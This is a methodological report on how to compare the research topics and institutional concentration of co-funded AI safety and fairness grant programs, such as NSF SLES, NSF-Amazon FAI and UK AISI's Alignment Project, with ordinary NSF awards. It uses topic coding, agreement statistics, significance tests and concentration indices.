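NSF's figures for FAI and SLES measure different things. NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* states that the budgets in its list of FAI awards include only NSF's portion. This very likely explains the low amounts that Amazon Science listed for the 2022 awards. NSF announced up to $9.5 million for those 13 projects, an average of about $731,000, within the call's range of $600,000 to $1 million. The $9.5 million probably includes Amazon's share. The $392,993 listed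 for several projects would also fit the range if Amazon had matched it, for a total of $785,986.

NSF's amounts for SLES should already include the philanthropic money, because Open Philanthropy paid it to NSF.

Any measure weighted by money will give FAI projects too little weight next to SLES projects or ordinary NSF awards. Comparisons within FAI are reliable only if Amazon paid the same fraction of every project. Suppose two projects each received $800,000, and Amazon paid half of the first and a quarter of the second. NSF's list would show $400,000 and $600,000, so the second project would seem to have received 60 percent of the money instead of half.

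The main comparison should therefore count projects. Award amounts can serve as a second measure for SLES, but for FAI the analyst would first need to know how much Amazon paid each project. For the Alignment Project, even the full cash amounts would leave out the computing credits and expert support that AISI also offered.

### The grant terminations of 2025

In April 2025, NSF began terminating grants that it considered out of line with its priorities. NSF's *Updates on Priorities* (2025) lists diversity, environmental justice and misinformation among the affected subjects. By 21 May, NSF's public list contained 1,752 terminated grants worth $1.4 billion, according to *NSF Releases List of Terminated Grants* (2025) by COSSA, an association that represents social scientists.

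The API has no field for termination. When NSF ends a grant early, it changes the end date, so a four-year project cut after two years looks like an ordinary two-year project. Reinstated grants are even harder to spot. In June 2025, a federal court ordered NSF to restore terminated grants to University of California researchers. NSF reinstated 114 awards at 45 institutions and restored their original end dates, so their entries may now look as if they were never terminated. University of California campuses take part in three of the 11 first-round SLES projects.

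It is unclear whether the terminations included any SLES or FAI awards, but at least three were at risk. Harvard University has one project in the first SLES round and one in the 2022 FAI round. The American Educational Research Association's *NSF Continues Grant Terminations* (2025) reported that nearly 200 of the terminated grants were part of a general termination of Harvard's awards. NSF would probably have cut both projects if they were still running. The FAI project may already have ended, since awards in that round lasted up to three years.

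The third is BRIMI, a University of Connecticut project in FAI on bias in medical information. IBJ's *Federal science cuts roil university labs*, a news report on the early terminations, mentions a computer scientist who lost a grant for studying how AI tools could reduce bias in medical information. The description fits BRIMI, but only an award number could confirm the match. In *BRIMI*, the project's leader, Dori-Hacohen, also promised a Twitter bot to flag biased or false medical claims, which would have brought the project close to the misinformation research that NSF was cutting.

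An analyst could settle all three cases by checking award numbers against lists of terminated grants. A file from R for Data Science (2025), an online community of data analysts, covers terminations up to early May 2025 and links each grant to its NSF entry. Grant Witness has a more current list. *NSF grant data update* (Scott, 2026) explains that the list now includes a history of events for each grant and preserves the amount spent by the time of the first disruption.

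NSF's own list needs more caution. Grant Witness found that the version of 22 May 2025 included more than 90 grants whose termination dates fell after they had already ended. Ross (2026) noted in *New Grant Disruptions at NSF* that NSF hadn't updated the list since June 2025, and warned that suspensions don't appear in public grant records. In April 2026, NSF suspended 18 grants at the University of California, Berkeley, including two that it had already terminated and then restored under the court order.

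It would also help to compare current entries with an archive's 25 April 2025 copy of the full set of award files that NSF (2025) offered for download. Physics Today's *A crowdsourced database tracks US science grant cancellations* reports that NSF announced the first round of cuts that month, so the copy predates most of the terminations but perhaps not all.

Terminated awards should stay in the dataset. The comparison is about what each program chose to fund, and a cut in 2025 has no bearing on why NSF selected a project in 2022. Removing these awards would also distort the portfolios, because the cuts affected some subjects and universities more than others. Where possible, the analyst should restore the original end dates and amounts.

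### What the public records leave out

The public records for all of these programs omit declined proposals, reviewers' scores and written reviews, which an analyst would need to separate reviewers' preferences from applicants' choices. For example, AISI has not published who submitted the more than 700 applications that the Alignment Project turned down, or what they proposed.

The records for pooled programs also don't link each award to a funder. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, about a fifth, but AISI's announcement doesn't identify the projects this money supported. In SLES, the partnership sentence credits the program's partners but doesn't give their share of the award. An analyst therefore can't compare the projects a co-funder paid for with those the government paid for in the same program.

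Even a full breakdown might not show which project OpenAI's money made possible. If the money went to a project that AISI would have funded anyway, it freed government money for another project, which the accounts would list as publicly funded.

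## Comparing research topics from award abstracts

After assembling the records, an analyst can sort the projects by topic and compare each topic's share in the two programs. The main source is the *award abstract*, a short description of a funded project in a funder's database or announcement. Researchers and agency staff write abstracts for the public after the project is funded, leaving out most of the technical plan and often reusing wording from the call for proposals.

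### How far to trust an abstract

Abstracts contain information about what a program funds. *Topics and trends in NSF ocean sciences awards* (2018) describes software that sorted the abstracts of NSF's ocean science awards into 20 topics without using information about which program made each award. The topics matched the division's ten largest programs "remarkably well". The match could also arise because applicants describe ordinary work in the vocabulary of the program they apply to.

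At least one SLES award fits that explanation. In the call's synopsis, NSF wrote that AI systems "rapidly increase in size, acquire new capabilities", and that safety requires systems "robust to extreme events" and monitoring for "anomalous and unsafe behavior". The opening lines of the CPS-VO abstract on combining model-based and model-free learning repeat all three phrases almost word for word. A coder who read only those lines would label the project as robustness and monitoring, as they would any other project with the same opening. The labels happen to be right in this case, since a slide on the project lists a monitoring strategy among its planned solutions.

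Deleting borrowed sentences before coding would remedy this, because coders would then judge only what the researchers added. An analyst could remove every sentence that shares, for example, five consecutive words with the program's call, and treat the comparator's abstracts the same way using the comparator's call.

Short summaries have the opposite problem, because they omit details a coder needs. NSF's 2023 announcement gave each SLES project a sentence or two. It described one project at the University of Pennsylvania and Berkeley as reducing uncertainty for learning-enabled systems in unknown environments. According to Mallon (2023), in *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*, the team plans to test its methods on a four-legged robot in a search-and-rescue scenario and may use adversarial training, which prepares a system for the worst inputs it could meet. NSF's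 summary omits both the robot and the adversarial training.

Agencies can compare research topics better than outsiders can, because they have more than the abstracts. *Analysis of the health economics portfolio*, a study of grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), applied a classifier to each application's abstract, specific aims and research plan. Outsiders rarely have the aims or the plan.

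If rewriting abstracts with language models became common after 2022, software that compares FAI abstracts with SLES abstracts may partly detect a change in writing style instead of a difference in topic. Matching awards by year removes most of this risk. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (2026) describes a way to estimate how much of the text in NSF abstracts a language model has altered. The researchers took 6,000 abstracts of awards that began in 2021, had GPT-3.5 reduce each one to bullet points and expand it again, and compared word frequencies in the two versions.

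### A procedure for coding by hand

*Topic coding* means assigning each award to one or more topics by stated rules. The analyst should settle the topics and their definitions before reading any awards. Otherwise, they could easily invent a category that happens to separate the two programs.

The list of topics shouldn't come from only one of the calls. AISI arranged the Alignment Project's priority areas by academic discipline, from the most theoretical to the most empirical, while NSF wrote the SLES call around the behaviour of systems. "Economics" and "monitoring" are different kinds of category, and one project could belong to both, so it is better to record the safety problem and the research method separately. Existing surveys of the field can supply some of the topics. For example, Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* assigns research themes to projects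 from four AI safety training programs.

Each award should be allowed several topic labels. *Mapping Scientific Literature with Large Language Models and Topic Modeling* (2025) checked a language model's labels on 303 engineering abstracts and found them only 52.5 percent accurate when each abstract could have just one correct topic. According to the paper, this figure may understate the model's reliability, because many abstracts span more than one subfield.

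Two people should code every award independently, without knowing who funded it. The analyst has to remove the investigators, the institutions, any "SLES" or "FAI" label and the sentence about the partnership, then shuffle the abstracts from both programs together. Some abstracts will still be identifiable by phrases from the call, which is another reason to delete those phrases before coding.

Coders will sometimes agree by luck, especially on a rare topic, where both say "no" most of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

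κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of awards on which the coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each one uses the label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two coders decide whether each of 31 projects concerns generative models. Both say yes to 5 and no to 22, and each says yes alone to 2. They agree on 27 of 31, or 87 percent. Each says yes to 7 projects in total, so chance agreement is (7/31)² + (24/31)² = 0.65, and kappa is only 0.63.

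Kappa can be misleadingly low when a topic is almost absent. If one coder finds a single interpretability project among the 31 and the other finds none, they agree on 97 percent of the projects, yet kappa is 0. An analyst should therefore calculate kappa separately for each topic and report the raw agreement beside it. A third coder or a discussion can settle the disputed cases.

### What software can add

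Keyword counts are the quickest method but the least reliable. *The National Institutes of Health funding for clinical research applying machine learning* began with a keyword search that returned 1,960 projects, of which only 535 qualified.

A *topic model* finds groups of words that tend to occur together and treats each group as a topic, so nobody has to list the topics in advance. *Impact of Model Settings on the Text-based Rao Diversity Index* cites two well-known applications to research awards, by Talley and colleagues (2011) for NIH and by Nichols (2014) for NSF. In *A topic model approach to measuring interdisciplinarity at the National Science Foundation*, Nichols used a topic map of every award NSF issued between 2000 and 2011 to measure how interdisciplinary the agency's research was.

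These models suit large collections. *Turtling*, a more recent NIH model, covers 466,730 grant texts. A model trained on 20 SLES abstracts would produce mostly noise, so the analyst would have to train it on thousands of NSF computing awards and then see where the SLES awards fall. Wording borrowed from the calls is a problem here too. *Turtling* reports that topics from earlier NIH models correlated robustly with particular institutes. That is reassuring for mapping NIH, but in a comparison of two programs, such a correlation could reflect the wording of the calls.

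*Text embeddings* turn each abstract into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. An analyst can then measure whether SLES awards are closer to each other than to the comparator's awards. This method needs no topic list either, but it gives only a distance, so someone still has to read the abstracts to learn what differs. An abstract's length and style also affect its numbers.

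A language model can instead apply the same written definitions as the human coders. Recent tests of this approach are encouraging but uneven. In *When AI Meets Science* (2026), five people coded 911 paper abstracts, with three people coding each one. On the first task, identifying a paper's methods, 90.5 percent of the model's positive answers were correct, and it found 99.1 percent of the true cases. Those figures compare the model's answers with labels the coders had agreed on, which probably left out the hardest abstracts. The coders agreed with each other only 79.1 percent of the time on that task and 75.4 percent of the time on whether a method counted as AI.

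*National Institutes of Health funding for venous thromboembolism research*, a study of grants on blood clots, found a wider gap between human reviewers and a language model. The two reviewers had a kappa of 0.95 with each other. When the model was added as a third rater, agreement fell to 0.71 on a version of kappa for several raters. If that is roughly the average of the three pairs, the model's kappa with each reviewer was only about 0.6.

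Hand coding a portfolio of 10 to 60 projects takes a day or so, so there is little reason to replace it. A language model is more useful for screening the comparators, where someone must first pick out the projects on learning systems from a much larger set of awards. It can also serve as an extra coder, and the awards it codes differently from the human coders are worth rereading.

### Coding 31 projects

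The table applies 11 labels to the 11 SLES projects that NSF announced in 2023 and the 20 Systemic AI Safety Grants listed in the UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*. A project can have several labels. One coder, who knew the funders, assigned the labels in a single pass, so the counts illustrate the procedure and are no substitute for blind double coding. The coder used NSF's titles and summaries for the SLES projects. For the systemic grants, the coder used the titles and consulted AISI's description of the portfolio's focus areas when a title was ambiguous.

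| Label | Applies if the project... | SLES (11) | Systemic grants (20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical systems | concerns AI that controls robots, vehicles, power grids or similar equipment | 4 | 2 |
| Generative models | names language models, generative AI or AI-generated data | 2 | 4 |
| Guarantees | aims to prove, certify or bound a system's behaviour | 6 | 2 |
| Unfamiliar conditions | concerns rare events or situations unlike the training data | 6 | 0 |
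| Monitoring | watches a system in use or adds fail-safes | 4 | 1 |
| Testing | evaluates systems or searches for failures | 4 | 3 |
| Several AI systems | studies how AI systems cooperate or compete | 1 | 3 |
| Security and privacy | protects against attackers or exposure of private data | 0 | 3 |
| People and institutions | studies workplaces, professions, regulators, public services or public information | 0 | 10 |
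| Aims and choices | concerns what a system should pursue or how it should choose | 0 | 1 |
| Model internals | inspects the workings of a trained model | 0 | 0 |
| Unclear | has a description too vague to code | 0 | 2 |

The two columns differ greatly, as expected, because the systemic grants came from another country's agency and a call on a different subject. They are therefore not a comparator for SLES. Half of the systemic grants are on people and institutions, which AISI had asked for, and SLES has no security grants because NSF excluded that topic. The columns still show how the coding works and what the first SLES cohort looks like.

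Guarantees and unfamiliar conditions are the most common themes in SLES. Eight of the 11 projects are labeled for unfamiliar conditions, monitoring or both, which are the two requirements in NSF's synopsis. It is hard to tell how much of this reflects the research and how much reflects the vocabulary.

Only two summaries concern generative models. Harvard's project develops checks and fail-safes for technologies like ChatGPT, and the project at UCLA and Illinois concerns "sequential generation", in which a system produces its output piece by piece, as a language model does. Timing may explain part of this, since the first SLES deadline came six months after ChatGPT's release, but the program's origins probably explain more. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), which reports on a workshop for SLES investigators and other safety researchers, says the catalyst for SLES was the safety of autonomous systems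 in control and robotics. It calls the safety of chatbots no less important but less well defined. SLES required every proposal to state a safety property, which suited research on robots better than research on chatbots.

None of the 11 summaries in the first cohort centres on model internals, although the SLES call mentioned such work and an analyst could have expected the co-funders' interest in advanced AI to favour it. But 11 projects is a small sample. A program that gave one award in five to such work on average would still give none among 11 about 9 percent of the time.

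### Hard cases

In CRASH, a University of Virginia project, researchers generate rare but realistic traffic situations that make self-driving software fail, then improve the software so that it doesn't fail again. The right labels are physical systems, unfamiliar conditions and testing. A keyword search would also label the project as security because its title includes "adversarial scenarios", but it involves no attacker. By contrast, Kong, in *Security Foundations of Safe Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, an NSF award outside SLES, describes a system that learned to be safe but remains vulnerable to attacks during training or operation. A usable rule is to apply the security label only if the abstract mentions someone who intends harm.

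Princeton's "maximally-symbolic safety supervisor" is a borderline case for the model internals label. A supervisor built from symbols may well be easier for people to understand than a neural network. But the researchers are building it to monitor a robot from outside, and NSF's summary doesn't mention examining the inside of the robot's own model. A broader label for any work that makes AI easier to understand might include it.

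Abstracts also list benefits that the researchers will not study directly. NSF wrote that the work at UCLA and Illinois would prevent bias and align AI with human values. The coding above ignores such promised benefits, because counting them would add labels for fairness and aims to a project whose research is on algorithms for assessing safety and enforcing constraints.

A title alone is sometimes not enough to identify an award's topic. "Building Resilience and Accountability in Artificial Intelligence Navigation", at the University of East Anglia and the University of Sussex, could be about vehicles or about helping people find their way through AI. Knowing the investigators can also mislead a coder. "AI and Hard Choices: The Parity Model" is led by Nick Hawes and Ruth Chang, and the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience* identifies Hawes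 as director of the Oxford Robotics Institute. But the award's title fits decision theory, one of AISI's focus areas, far better than robotics.

The definition of generative models affects this comparison more than any single project does, so the analyst must settle it before counting. Four of the 20 systemic grants (20 percent) name language models, generative agents or AI-generated data, almost the same share as in SLES (18 percent). One more, on disinformation, appears to study synthetic content. Another five have titles about "AI agents" or "agentic AI", and most such agents were built on language models by 2025. Counting all ten raises the systemic share to 50 percent, which makes the two programs look very different.

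### The other awards

The only project identified so far from the second SLES cohort is by Andreas Malikopoulos at Cornell and Kyriakos Vamvoudakis at Georgia Tech. Its award number, IIS-2415478, is consistent with the January 2024 deadline. Including it would raise the counts for monitoring, unfamiliar conditions and guarantees, and leave model internals at 0 of 12.

A proper comparison needs the full FMitF and CPS portfolios, but a few NSF awards made without the philanthropies suggest what it might find. Lahijanian, Frew and Zamani's *Formal Methods and Machine Learning for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems* (2024) combines machine learning with formal methods to control vehicles, power grids and space equipment. Ruchkin's *Rigorous Assumption Engineering for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* addresses rare events and distribution shifts, and Nuzzo's *High-Assurance Design of Learning-Enabled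 Cyber-Physical Systems with Deep Contracts* aims at dependable design for machines such as self-driving cars. Any of the three would fit among the SLES awards. Because all of them come from a meeting or website for cyber-physical systems researchers, their focus on physical machines is expected and can't be used to estimate what share of awards have that focus. They do show that NSF funded this kind of safety research through other channels.

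FAI needs different labels, because nearly every project would fall under "fairness" on a general safety list. NSF (2021) described 11 projects in a line each, and NSF published the titles of 13 more in 2022. These 24 are the full set except for the ten projects from 2020. Six of the 24 concern speech, language or images, which are technologies Amazon sells, and one concerns auctions, pricing and marketing. None mentions logistics, although the 2021 call listed it. At least nine concern health, education, the courts or other public services, including one that uses language technology to make legal documents readable. These topics don't suggest a portfolio built around Amazon's business, but judging whether six is many requires knowing the share of speech, language and image projects among ordinary NSF fairness awards from the same years.

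Three FAI projects involve explaining AI decisions, one in juvenile justice, one in critical care and one in a general tool for users. All three would count as interpretability under a broad definition. One builds on decision trees, whose workings people can read directly.

Public descriptions give a clear topic for six of the Alignment Project's 60 awards. The UK AI Security Institute described three. LawZero, a non-profit, is designing an AI system with little agency and reasoning that people can follow. Economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere study the rules and incentives around deployed AI, and physicists at Stanford are trying to make training outcomes more predictable. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two more awards, one for a mathematical model of how training could produce a dangerously misaligned system and one for a study of what data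 would let AI agents reflect people's honest preferences. The sixth is about models' ability to detect that someone is testing them, according to the ELLIS Institute (2026). Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, announced two other projects on trustworthy AI.

None of the six projects concerns robots, and at least three would get the label for aims and choices, which no SLES project has. But the six are not a random sample, because AISI picked three to illustrate the program's range and institutions publicised the others. None clearly centres on model internals, but Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* lists interpretability as a priority area, and the other 54 projects may well include some work on it. Coding AISI's full list of awardees would show whether they do. No label in the table above fits the Stanford work on training well, which shows the risk of applying one program's topic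 list to another without checking that it covers both calls.

### Measuring the difference between two portfolios

The *Jensen-Shannon distance* summarises how far apart two distributions of topics are. Let p_i be topic i's share in one program, q_i its share in the other, and m_i the average of the two. Then

D = √[ ½ Σ p_i log₂(p_i / m_i) + ½ Σ q_i log₂(q_i / m_i) ]

The result is 0 if the programs' shares are identical and 1 if the programs have no topic in common. It can still be calculated when a topic is missing from one program, because that program's share for the topic is 0. Each program's shares must add up to 1, so a project with three labels contributes a third to each.

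The distance between the SLES and systemic grants is about 0.75, leaving out the two unclear titles. The label for people and institutions accounts for roughly two-fifths of the sum under the square root. The distance alone doesn't show which topics differ, so an analyst should always print the shares beside it.

Chance also makes small portfolios look further apart than they are. If two programs each made 20 awards at random from the same ten equally common topics, the distance between them would still average a little over 0.4. To account for this, the analyst can run a permutation test, which pools the projects, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, recalculates the distance, and repeats this several thousand times. If fewer than 5 percent of the random splits produce a distance at least as large as the observed one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

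For one topic, *Fisher's exact test* is more direct. Take N projects in total, K of which have the label, and suppose one program made n of the N awards. If the label had nothing to do with the program, the chance that exactly a of its awards would have it is

P(a) = C(K, a) × C(N − K, n − a) / C(N, n)

where C(x, y) is the number of ways to choose y items from x. The p-value is the sum of these chances over every outcome no more likely than the observed one. For people and institutions, with 0 of 11 against 10 of 20, it is 0.005. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, and the wording of the two calls a good one.

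The comparison for physical systems shows how much such results can depend on the text used for coding. Based on NSF's summaries, 4 of 11 SLES projects involve physical systems, against 2 of 20 systemic grants (p = 0.15). Longer descriptions would add two SLES projects, the one with Mallon's four-legged robot and the Nebraska and Augusta project, whose abstract on Xiang's university page mentions collisions with vehicles, bicycles and pedestrians. With 6 of 11, p falls to 0.01, but this compares full descriptions of SLES projects with only the titles of systemic grants. Three more systemic grants, on telecoms, high-hazard industry and "navigation", might also involve physical equipment. If all three did, the count would be 6 of 11 against 5 of 20, and p would rise to 0.13. Both portfolios therefore have to be coded from texts of similar length and detail.

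### How large a gap 20 awards can reveal

*Statistical power* is the chance that a test will detect a difference that exists. Twenty awards each is a fair assumption for SLES and FMitF's research track, but it becomes optimistic once the analyst drops FMitF projects that don't involve learning systems.

Suppose a topic's true share is 10 percent in the comparator. The table gives the chance that Fisher's test, at the 5 percent level, would detect a larger share in the co-funded program.

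| True share in the comparator | True share in the co-funded program | Chance of detecting the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 24% |
| 10% | 50% | 74% |
| 10% | 55% | 84% |

Researchers usually want at least an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. With 20 awards from each program, a topic's share would have to differ by about 43 percentage points to reach that. If a co-funder tripled a topic's share from 10 to 30 percent, that would be a large effect on the program, but the test would fail to detect it three times out of four. If SLES had no interpretability awards among 20, the comparator would need at least 5 among 20 for the difference to be statistically significant.

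Testing many topics raises the chance of at least one false positive, which can be as high as 40 percent with ten independent tests at the 5 percent level. The analyst should name one or two main topics in advance and can report the rest as exploratory. Interpretability is an obvious choice for a main topic given the SLES call.

A larger comparison group would help somewhat. If CPS and other programs supplied 200 suitable awards against SLES's 20, the chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 30 percent would increase to between 50 and 60 percent. An 80 percent chance would require about 70 projects in each group, more than any of the three co-funded programs has announced.

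## Measuring how concentrated awards are among institutions

*Institutional concentration* is the extent to which a program's awards or money go to a few institutions. A co-funder might raise it by steering money towards universities it already knows, or lower it by attracting groups that had never worked on AI safety. To detect either effect, an analyst needs a measure that doesn't change merely because one program made fewer awards. In programs with 10 or 20 awards, the common measures are all affected by the number of awards, though one of them is easy to correct.

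### Three measures

The simplest way to count is to assign each project to its lead institution, which here means the first one listed in the funder's announcement. Of the 11 SLES projects NSF announced in 2023, the University of Pennsylvania leads two and nine other universities lead one each.

The *top-k share* is the fraction of awards that go to the k institutions with the most awards. For SLES, the top-1 share is 18 percent and the top-3 share is 36 percent. These figures are easy to understand, but they don't show how the remaining awards are distributed. If the top-1 share is 20 percent, the rest could be split among four institutions with 20 percent each or eighty with 1 percent each.

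The *Gini coefficient*, which economists use for income inequality, compares every institution with every other. If institution i has xᵢ awards, and m institutions have T awards between them, then

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2mT)

The Gini coefficient is 0 if every institution has the same number of awards and approaches 1 if one institution has them all. For SLES it is 0.08 if the analyst counts only universities that won awards, but 0.95 if the analyst also counts 190 unsuccessful ones. The coefficient also does not reflect the number of winners, so a program that split its awards equally between two universities would score 0, as would one that split them equally among fifty. Katz and Matter (2017) add in *On the Biomedical Elite* that it is too sensitive to changes in the middle of a distribution and not sensitive enough to changes at the ends.

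The *Herfindahl-Hirschman index* is the sum of the squared shares. Economists use it to judge whether a few firms dominate a market. If institution i has nᵢ of a program's N awards, then

H = Σ (nᵢ / N)²

H is the chance that two awards picked at random, with the first put back before the second is picked, are at the same institution. Because H squares each institution's share of the awards, it depends mostly on the largest institutions, and very different programs can have nearly the same H. For example, H is 0.10 for a program whose awards are split equally among ten universities and 0.097 for one in which one university has 30 percent of the awards and seventy others have 1 percent each.

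All three measures also leave out which institutions won, so a program that made one award to each of the twenty richest universities in the country would look perfectly even.

### Why small programs look concentrated

With N awards, the index can't be lower than 1/N. Eleven awards to 11 different universities give 0.091, and 20 awards to 20 universities give 0.05, although neither program favoured anyone. More generally, if S is the concentration that a program would show after a very large number of awards, the index for N awards will on average be

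S + (1 − S) / N

The corrected index removes the second term:

H* = Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / (N(N − 1))

This is the chance that two different awards drawn at random are at the same institution, because the first award is no longer put back before the second is drawn. An institution with a single award adds nothing to the sum, so the lowest possible value is 0 for a program of any size.

For SLES, the raw index is (2² + 9 × 1²) / 11² = 13/121, or 0.107. Only Pennsylvania, with two awards, contributes to the corrected index, which is (2 × 1) / (11 × 10) = 2/110, or 0.018.

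In the UK AI Security Institute's list of 20 Systemic AI Safety Grants, Oxford leads three projects, Edinburgh and King's College London lead two each, and 13 other organisations lead one each. The raw index is (9 + 4 + 4 + 13) / 400, or 0.075. The corrected index is (6 + 2 + 2) / 380, or 0.026.

SLES looks more concentrated on the raw index but less concentrated on the corrected one, because about 85 percent of its raw value is the lowest possible for a program with 11 awards.

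This example illustrates the arithmetic and is not a finding about co-funding. The two calls were on different subjects. Britain also has far fewer research universities than the United States, so a program that requires British leads will probably have more repeat winners regardless of who funds it.

The corrected figures are fragile even as a description of the two programs, because few pairs of projects share a lead institution. The 11 SLES projects form 55 pairs, of which 1 shares a lead institution, compared with 5 of 190 pairs among the systemic grants. If Pennsylvania had won one more SLES project in place of another university, the SLES index would have tripled to 0.055, about twice that of the systemic grants.

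Another way to adjust for the number of awards is to draw 11 systemic grants at random, count the different lead institutions, and repeat this many times. The average would be 9.7, while SLES has 10. The same method works for the top-k share and the Gini coefficient, which also depend on the number of awards.

### Partners, campuses and money

Six of the SLES projects and seven of the systemic grants have partners as well as a lead institution, so the next table counts a "place" each time an institution takes part in a project. For the 2022 FAI awards, the table includes only the lead institution because NSF named one university for each award.

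| Awards | Institutions counted | Places | Different institutions | Raw index | Corrected index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLES, 2023 | Leads | 11 | 10 | 0.107 | 0.018 |
| SLES, 2023 | Leads and partners | 18 | 15 | 0.074 | 0.020 |
| Systemic grants | Leads | 20 | 16 | 0.075 | 0.026 |
| Systemic grants | Leads and partners | 30 | 25 | 0.049 | 0.016 |
| FAI, 2022 | Leads | 13 | 12 | 0.089 | 0.013 |

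When partners are included, SLES is again slightly more concentrated. Berkeley is a partner in two SLES projects, and the University of Illinois leads one and is a partner in another. Most partners in the systemic grants appear only once, and many are unusual recipients of research funding, such as Seabot Maritime and Frontier Robotics.

Strictly speaking, pairs of institutions within the same project shouldn't count, because they can't be the same institution. Leaving them out gives 0.021 for SLES and 0.017 for the systemic grants, which doesn't change their order. The analyst should decide before seeing the results whether the main comparison will use leads or all participants. Leads are probably better for showing whom the funders backed, and all participants for showing how widely the work is spread.

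The definition of an institution matters just as much. Counting the University of California as one institution instead of separate campuses gives it three places in SLES and raises the corrected index with partners from 0.020 to 0.033. In Britain's systemic grants, one Oxford project lists both McGill University and Mila, a Montreal institute whose members include McGill professors. Katz and Matter faced the same problem with NIH data, where Harvard Medical School and Harvard's main campus are different organisations. They thought this probably made funding look less concentrated than it was.

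An analyst can also measure concentration by each institution's share of the money. According to Mallon, one of Pennsylvania's SLES projects is in the smaller Foundation class and the other is in the larger Synergy class. If both received the maximum for their class, Pennsylvania's projects would have $2.3 million of the $10.9 million total, or 21 percent of the money, compared with 18 percent of the projects.

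The correction for small numbers needs a different form here. If wⱼ is project j's share of the money and H is the raw index based on money, then

H* = (H − Σ wⱼ²) / (1 − Σ wⱼ²)

The index based on money gives the same result as the one based on counts when all projects receive the same amount. If the other nine SLES leads divided the rest of the money equally, the index would be 0.022 instead of 0.018. Pennsylvania shares its Foundation project with Berkeley, so its own share of the money is presumably smaller than assumed here.

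Measuring concentration by money instead of by number of projects makes little difference in SLES because the awards are fairly similar in size. It could matter far more in the Alignment Project, whose grants ranged twentyfold, from £50,000 to £1 million, according to UK AISI. A university with a few large grants there could have a dominant share of the money but only a small share of the projects.

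### SLES and its closest comparator

The comparison relevant to co-funding, between SLES and NSF's formal-methods program, FMitF, has not yet been made. An analyst would calculate the corrected index for SLES and for FMitF's research-track projects on learning systems. For linked awards, the analyst would also need to identify each project's lead university. In SLES's Nebraska and Augusta project, the lead has the lower award number, but that may not be true of other projects.

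The comparison would be imprecise. If SLES made 20 awards and FMitF 21, there would be 190 and 210 pairs of awards to check. With a true index of 0.02, each program should have about four pairs with the same lead institution. By a rough calculation that treats these matches as independent, the comparison would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if SLES's true concentration were more than four times FMitF's. The ratio would probably need to be even higher because matches are not independent. For example, a third award to one university adds two matches at once.

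If only ten FMitF projects concern learning systems, they form 45 pairs. At a true index of 0.02, the expected number of matches is less than one, so the estimate would most likely be either 0 (no matches) or 0.022 (one match). The larger Cyber-Physical Systems program would give a steadier estimate.

Even a clear difference could have a cause other than the philanthropies' involvement. FMitF's team rule could make its awards more concentrated than those of SLES, because formal-methods experts may work in relatively few departments.

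### How far FAI and the Alignment Project reached

The 13 FAI projects that NSF announced in 2022 went to 12 universities in 11 states. The recipients included Bowling Green State University as well as Harvard and Columbia, and only the University of Maryland received two projects. The first 11 SLES projects involve 15 institutions in 13 states. Harvard and the universities of Illinois and Pennsylvania appear in both groups.

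Awards in FAI's previous round were more concentrated. Spice (2021) reported in *CMU Researchers Win NSF-Amazon Fairness in AI Awards* that three Carnegie Mellon University teams had won funding. With 11 projects in that round, the corrected index must be at least 0.055, even if the other eight projects all went to different universities. A year later it was 0.013. NSF ran and Amazon co-funded both rounds, yet the index fell by at least three quarters. A gap of that size between SLES and FMitF would therefore be weak evidence of a co-funder's influence.

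The analyst should also pool a program's rounds before calculating the index, because a university that wins once every year doesn't appear as a repeat winner in any single round. For SLES, including the only known second-round project, at Cornell and Georgia Tech, adds two new institutions and lowers the index for leads to 0.015.

The Alignment Project's 60 projects come from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The systemic grants reach three countries, Britain plus partners in Canada and Australia, but their rules required a British lead. The Alignment Project's wider reach therefore follows from who could apply, whether or not the co-funders wanted an international program.

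Eight is also few compared with the 42 countries that UK AISI counted among the applicants. If the 800 applications had come evenly from all 42 countries, with the same chance of success everywhere, about 32 countries would have won at least one award. Either most applications came from a few countries, or applicants from some countries did much better than others. The first explanation probably accounts for much of the gap, since a country with five applications would have had only about a one-in-three chance of winning anything.

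The 60 projects have at most 60 lead institutions, or 13 percent of the 466 institutions that applied. Stanford researchers take part in at least three of the projects, including two announced by one of its departments. An analyst could calculate the full concentration index from AISI's list of awardees.

### Whether the money goes to universities that already have plenty

An even spread of awards can still favour rich universities, so the analyst needs a separate measure of how well funded each winner already was. NSF ranks American universities by research spending in an annual survey. The analyst can take the ranking from the year before each call and compare how many of each program's projects went to the top 10 universities, the next 40 and the rest.

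*Evaluating the Role of Science Philanthropy in American Research Universities* (Murray, 2013) compares three groups of universities by their spending on science and engineering research in 2009. The top 10 spent almost $1 billion each, the next 40 averaged $480 million, and the remaining 900 or so averaged $45 million.

Total spending is a crude measure for AI programs because much of it goes to medical research. A university with a large medical school can rank high while doing little computing research, and Princeton, which has no medical school, ranks lower than the standing of its computer scientists would suggest. NSF's survey also reports spending by field, so the analyst should rank universities by spending on computing research and use total spending as a check. Neither ranking covers LawZero, a non-profit with an Alignment Project award, or most of that program's foreign institutions.

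Pennsylvania, Michigan, Wisconsin and UCLA together lead five of the 11 SLES projects, and all four are among the country's largest research spenders. Large universities have more researchers who can apply, so this doesn't show that SLES favoured rich universities. If FMitF's winners rank about as high in research spending, NSF's ordinary applicants and reviewers would be enough to explain the SLES pattern.

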